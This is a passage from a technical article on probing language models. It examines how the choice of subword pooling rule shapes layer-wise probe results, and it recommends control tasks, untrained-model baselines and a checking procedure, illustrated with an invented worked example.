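Li and Subramani also say that word identity falls most sharply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, but this seems wrong even when each word is represented by its last piece. In their table of linear-probe scores, no Turkish model ends below 61.4 percent. Averaged over the six models for each language, accuracy in Turkish falls from 97 percent a quarter of the way through the model to 75 percent at the end, while accuracy in German falls from 87 to 59 percent.

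Earlier studies that compared the layers of English BERT also used only one pooling rule each. Liu and colleagues found that part-of-speech performance peaked at layer 8. That result would probably hold under another rule, because choosing the first or last piece makes so little difference on that task in English. Ács and colleagues didn't test parse trees, so we can't tell from their results whether Hewitt and Manning's comparison of layers would also hold.

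### The most exposed layers

A last-piece curve is most likely to mislead at the layers where the model is still assembling the word. For words in two pieces, Busigin and Pinter summarise this as 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. With four pieces, the last piece has most of the necessary information only at layer 5 or 6 in the rotary models and at layers 11 to 17 in the others. Adding 1 to these layer numbers converts them to the usual probing count.

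Information from the start of a word takes longest to reach the last piece. For three-piece words in Llama 2, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs that differed only in the first piece with pairs that differed only in the middle piece. The last piece had most of the distinguishing information by layer 5 when the first piece differed, and by layer 3 when the middle piece did. Last-piece pooling can therefore understate information about word identity, which often depends on the stem, across more layers than it does for a property marked near the end of the word.

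Plotting curves by relative depth, as Li and Subramani do, can create further differences between models. The three Pythia models that Busigin and Pinter tested all take seven layers to assemble most four-piece words, but they have 16, 24 and 32 layers, so this process takes up 44, 29 and 22 percent of the horizontal axis. At 25 percent depth, layer 12 of 48, GPT-2 XL has typically assembled two-piece words but not three-piece ones. At the same relative depth, Llama 2 has already assembled four-piece words. A difference between two such models at this depth may mean only that one has finished assembling its words.

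These depths were measured on artificially split words, so they are only a rough guide for naturally split ones. The upper half of a large rotary model should be fairly safe from this problem when the probe uses a word's last piece. Averaging the pieces isn't safe at any layer of a causal model, because the earlier pieces have no access to the end of the word.

BERT, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa also use learned positions. If they combine a word's pieces as slowly as the causal models with learned positions, the choice of pooling rule would affect results in most of their 12 layers. The large gap for Finnish case at layer 6 shows that information is still unevenly spread across a word's pieces halfway through, so the pooling rule can affect results even at a middle layer in these models.

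## Testing whether a result depends on the rule

Repeating the experiment with another pooling rule is the direct way to test whether the rule has shaped a result. This test is still needed with learned pooling because, although learned pooling can find the informative piece, it also makes the probe more powerful, and a powerful probe can learn things from its training data that the language model hasn't computed.

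### What learned pooling adds

The basic probe that Ács and colleagues used has about 40,000 parameters. Attention pooling raises the total to 77,000, because the network that scores the pieces is about as large as the classifier. The LSTM raises it to 330,000, nearly all of them in the pooling step. Each inflection task has 2,000 training words, so the LSTM probe has 165 parameters per training word.

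Attention quite reliably gives the most weight to the useful piece. On the inflection tasks, it gave the last piece the highest weight for 83.7 percent of the test words with mBERT and 81.5 percent with XLM-RoBERTa. The only exception was Arabic noun case, where the first piece had the highest weight for 60 percent of the words. This fits the first piece's small lead over the last in that task. These figures show which piece received the most weight but not how much, and in a word of three pieces the highest weight can be just 0.34.

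Attention is less dependable on phrases. Toshniwal and colleagues tested it on mention detection, where the probe decides whether a phrase refers to an entity. Even with 387,000 training examples, its scores varied widely between models and were worse than those of a plain average. The researchers took a first look at the learned weights but didn't find out why. On coreference, attention beat the average by 1.0 to 1.5 points in four large models, but it beat the max by at most 0.6. Those probes also learned how much weight to give each layer. With equal layer weights, attention scored between 0.2 points below the max and 0.1 above it, so its small lead over the max depended on the learned layer weights.

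Ács and colleagues suspect that the LSTM, which did well on part of speech, has too many parameters for inflection. The amount of training data may matter as much. A part-of-speech probe gets a label for every word in its training sentences, so 2,000 sentences of 15 words provide 30,000 labelled words, compared with 2,000 for an inflection probe. A poorly chosen LSTM size is a less likely explanation, since they chose the size on the inflection tasks.

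### Reading the model or computing the answer

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A weak probe can miss information that the model encodes, while a powerful one may learn part of the task itself. For example, the German ending *-en* marks the plural in *Frauen* ("women") but can mark case in the singular in *Studenten* ("student"). At layer 0, the model hasn't combined the stem with the ending. An LSTM that reads both pieces could learn the difference from its training examples, and the researcher might then attribute that knowledge to the model.

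*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises a way to make the disagreement more precise. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) divided a probe's average loss (its cross-entropy) into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(Y;h) + \text{error}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the probe sees the vector $h$, and $I(Y;h)$ is the amount by which the vector could reduce it. The error is the extra loss from a probe that makes imperfect use of the vector. Pooling can never add information about the label, so

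$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;u_1,\dots,u_k)$$

A learned rule can lose less of this information than a fixed one and can also arrange it so that the classifier makes fewer errors.

The pieces at layer 0 already identify the word's spelling, which is often enough to determine its tense or case. Finding that information in the pieces is therefore weak evidence that the model has processed it. Learned pooling is a good test of whether a word's pieces contain a property at all, but a poorer test of whether the model has made the property easy to read, unless the researcher also measures what the pooling network can learn on its own.

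### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks and selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, so *picnicked* might always be tagged as an adverb and *pool* as a preposition. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo with 45 tags.

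| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. A researcher who measured only the first would miss that the larger probe was much better at memorising. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help this probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy.

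ELMo has one vector per word, so Hewitt and Liang didn't have to pool. Using their test to compare pooling rules is harder, partly because the training and test sets need to share words. Control accuracy can't exceed the fraction of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. In Ács and colleagues' inflection data, no test word occurs in training, by design. Every pooling rule, even the LSTM, would therefore score at chance on the control task and look perfectly selective.

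The other difficulty is that pooling rules differ in how well their vectors identify a word. The last piece of a word often occurs in many other words, so a probe trained on it has more trouble memorising random labels. Last-piece pooling could therefore be more selective than mean pooling without representing the real property any better. Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the first layer makes word identity easier to read.

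Basing the control task on pieces would help with both problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a template for this. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another would succeed. States from early positions were more likely to succeed, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position.

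A researcher could give the same random label to all words that end in the same piece. A probe can learn these labels even when the training and test sets share no words, because the sets still share pieces. The researcher could also shuffle the real labels among words with the same last piece, which would show how much of the score that piece alone explains. If the probe does no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it is probably using only the last piece.

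Another option is to vary the size of the pooling network. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, trained probes of increasing width on real and shuffled labels to test whether the larger probes improved more on the real ones. The same test with 5, 50 and 500 hidden units in the attention scorer would show whether a learned rule's extra capacity does more than help it memorise.

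A high control score suggests that a probe may have learned the task itself, but doesn't prove it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real labels, although other tests in the paper indicated that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that a probe must learn random labels on its own. The model's vectors already help to identify words, and the probe can use that information to learn the labels.

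The task can also cause low selectivity. Li and Subramani report selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for dictionary forms, and they attribute the high accuracy on dictionary forms mostly to surface correlations. But the dictionary-form label depends almost entirely on the word. The real and control tasks both require the probe to recognise words, so we should expect similar scores.

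### Untrained models and spelling

Another check is to run the same probe on a model with random weights. Acs and colleagues (2023) did this for 247 inflection tasks, and the table gives the average accuracies.

| Source of the vectors | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained lookup table, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Entirely random model | 67.0 | 70.1 |
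| None (always the most common label) | 41.0 | 41.0 |

Even an entirely random model gives each vocabulary piece its own vector, so a probe can learn which endings go with which labels. Acs and colleagues found that masking neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the random models' scores by less than a point, which suggests that the probes relied almost entirely on the target word.

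Acs and colleagues decided against using random models as baselines, because a probe on a random model recognises words, while a trained model offers more abstract information. Random models are useful for checking a learned pooling rule for the same reason, since the rule might be recognising pieces by itself. Acs and colleagues probed only one piece per word, so their results don't show how much an LSTM would gain from a random model.

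The study's main baseline gives an idea of how large that gain could be. This small character-level LSTM, which learned from just the 2,000 training examples, averaged 85.0 percent, only 5.4 points below mBERT and 6.8 below XLM-RoBERTa. It had about as many parameters as the study's ordinary probe. An LSTM with 330,000 parameters could plausibly learn much of the same information from the identities of the pieces.

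Tenney and colleagues had already built such checks into their phrase probes, which use attention pooling. They trained the same probe on the lookup table alone and on a version of ELMo with random weights above the lookup layer. The comparison is fair because the pooling rule is the same in every version, so whatever it can learn by itself, it can learn in all of them.

### A checking procedure

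A researcher can find out whether a result depends on the pooling rule in eight steps:

1. Count the pieces of every test word and report the split rate.
2. Train separate probes on the first piece, the last piece, the mean and one learned rule, with the same training data and classifier.
3. Score split and unsplit words separately.
4. Repeat that comparison on split and unsplit words of similar frequency.
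5. Draw any layer curve under at least two rules, and draw one for unsplit words alone.
6. Test every rule on the same words with several random seeds, and estimate the uncertainty of the differences.
7. Choose the rule, layer and training settings on development data, before looking at the test scores.
8. Run the learned rule on an untrained copy of the model and on a control task.

Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules, especially in languages other than English. They suggest using the first and last pieces for a general picture, and attention and the LSTM as a further control. The procedure adds the mean because the first and last pieces can give similar results even when both leave out useful information. On Finnish part of speech with mBERT, for example, the mean scored more than a point higher than either. The mean also helps to interpret a learned rule's results.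 If the learned rule beats the last piece but not the mean, the gain probably comes from using more pieces rather than from added capacity.

Each pooling rule needs its own probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested max pooling with a direction fitted to last tokens, and the scores fell. As the paper notes, this shows only that the direction didn't transfer, and max pooling might do better with its own direction. To assess the differences between rules, the paper used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test items and compares both rules on each sample. It also corrected for making 18 comparisons, since some would probably look significant by chance.

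The frequency check matters because split words tend to be rarer, and Li and Subramani found that rare words and rare inflectional categories accounted for most of their probes' errors.

Choosing the best rule by its test score makes the result look better than it is. If four equally good rules each have an independent error of about 2 points, the highest of the four scores will on average be about 2 points too high. Testing all the rules on the same words makes their errors more alike, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The choice of layer can also favour one rule over another. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal chose each model's layer by the performance of plain mean pooling, so that the choice wouldn't favour whichever rule won. For words, the best layer can depend on the rule, so comparing the rules at every layer is safer.

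The same precautions apply to comparisons between models. McCarthy notes that the published scores of Latin part-of-speech taggers are often only a few points apart, and some of their developers used the first piece, while others used the last piece or the mean. A learned rule doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison either. In *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), which compared two ways of training a sentence encoder, attention pooling widened the differences between the encoders more than any other rule did.

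The extra runs take little compute once the hidden states are on disk. Ács and colleagues ran about 14,000 experiments in seven GPU days, or about 43 seconds each. At that speed, testing four rules on 13 layers with five seeds, which is 260 runs, would take about three hours.

### One data set, two conclusions

Suppose a researcher probes two bidirectional models, A and B, for tense in a language that marks it with endings. The figures here are invented. The models have the same tokenizer, which splits 800 of the 2,000 test verbs (40 percent). Half the verbs are in the past tense, so guessing scores 50 percent, and no verb appears in both the training and test sets. The table gives the accuracies at layer 8, which the researcher chose using development data.

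| Rule | A, unsplit | A, split | A, all | B, unsplit | B, split | B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 93 | 76 | 86.2 | 89 | 70 | 81.4 |
| Last piece | 94 | 90 | 92.4 | 90 | 84 | 87.6 |
| Mean | 94 | 87 | 91.2 | 90 | 82 | 86.8 |
| Attention | 94 | 91 | 92.8 | 90 | 85 | 88.0 |

The researcher wants to conclude that tense is easier to read from model A than from model B at this layer. Model A leads by 4.4 points with the mean and by 4.8 with the other three rules. It also leads by 4 points on unsplit words, where the choice of piece can't matter. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10 percent of the verbs, the standard error of the lead is about 0.7 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance and the conclusion holds. Using only the first piece would have lowered both models' scores by about 6 points but would not have changed the comparison.

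Next, the researcher checks whether splitting explains why model A does worse on split verbs. With the last piece, model A scores 94 on unsplit verbs and 90 on split ones. Among 300 verbs of each kind with similar frequencies, the scores are 91 and 90, a difference smaller than its standard error of 2.4 points. Most of the original gap therefore came from frequency. With the first piece, the scores for the same verbs are 90 and 77. Frequency can't account for that gap, so the pooling rule is the likely cause.

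The researcher also wants to conclude that model A works out tense gradually and represents it best at the final layer. This is based on the first-piece curve:

| Rule and words | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece, all | 76.0 | 81.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| Last piece, all | 89.8 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Mean, all | 88.2 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 87.6 |
| First piece, split | 55 | 64 | 76 | 84 |
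| Last piece, split | 88 | 91 | 90 | 86 |
| Last piece, unsplit | 91 | 94 | 94 | 90 |

This conclusion fails because accuracy with the last piece or the mean is already close to 90 percent at layer 0 and is lowest at the final layer. The unsplit verbs follow the same pattern, and they are the best evidence because all three rules give them the same vectors. The rise in the first-piece curve comes only from the split verbs, and it reflects how information about the ending reaches the first piece rather than when the model works out the tense.

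Finally, the researcher tries an LSTM, which scores 95 percent on split verbs at layer 8, compared with 90 percent for the last piece. On an untrained copy of model A, the LSTM scores 93 percent and the last piece scores 78 percent. Training the model therefore adds 12 points to the last-piece score and only 2 to the LSTM's. The LSTM can learn nearly everything it needs from the identities of the pieces, so its 95 percent is weak evidence of what model A has learned and doesn't show that the last piece misses any of it.

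### Signs of trouble

Some patterns in the results suggest that pooling, or a mistake in the code, is affecting them.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between two rules appears only in long words | One piece holds the information and averaging dilutes it, or the long words are rarer | Compare words with different numbers of pieces at similar frequencies |
| First, last and mean differ clearly on unsplit words | The script has matched words to the wrong pieces, or split words have distorted the probe's weights | Check that the vectors are identical, then train on unsplit words only |
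| A learned rule has a much higher control score than the mean | The pooling network is memorising | Make the network smaller and see whether real accuracy falls |
| A learned rule does nearly as well on an untrained model | The rule is working from the identities of the pieces | Report the gain over the untrained model |
| Attention favours one piece, but a probe on that piece does badly | The probe needs several pieces, or the weights are unreliable | Compare the weights across seeds |
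| The best rule changes from seed to seed | The difference is too small to measure | Treat the rules as tied |
| Two rules have identical scores on split words | The code is applying the same rule twice | Compare the pooled vectors |

A probe with high accuracy on its training data can still fail on test data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with large hidden layers, and 591 of them ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95 percent of the training examples. On test data, 426 of those 591 did so for fewer than 10 percent of the examples. The paper warns that a probe with attention could overfit in the same way.

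One of the 19 rules in Agarwal's benchmark was supposed to select tokens by their grammatical relations. Because of a parsing fault, it found no such relations in any passage and used the plain mean every time. Its scores were therefore identical to those of the mean, which is easy to overlook in a long table of results. Agarwal counts only 18 working rules for this reason.
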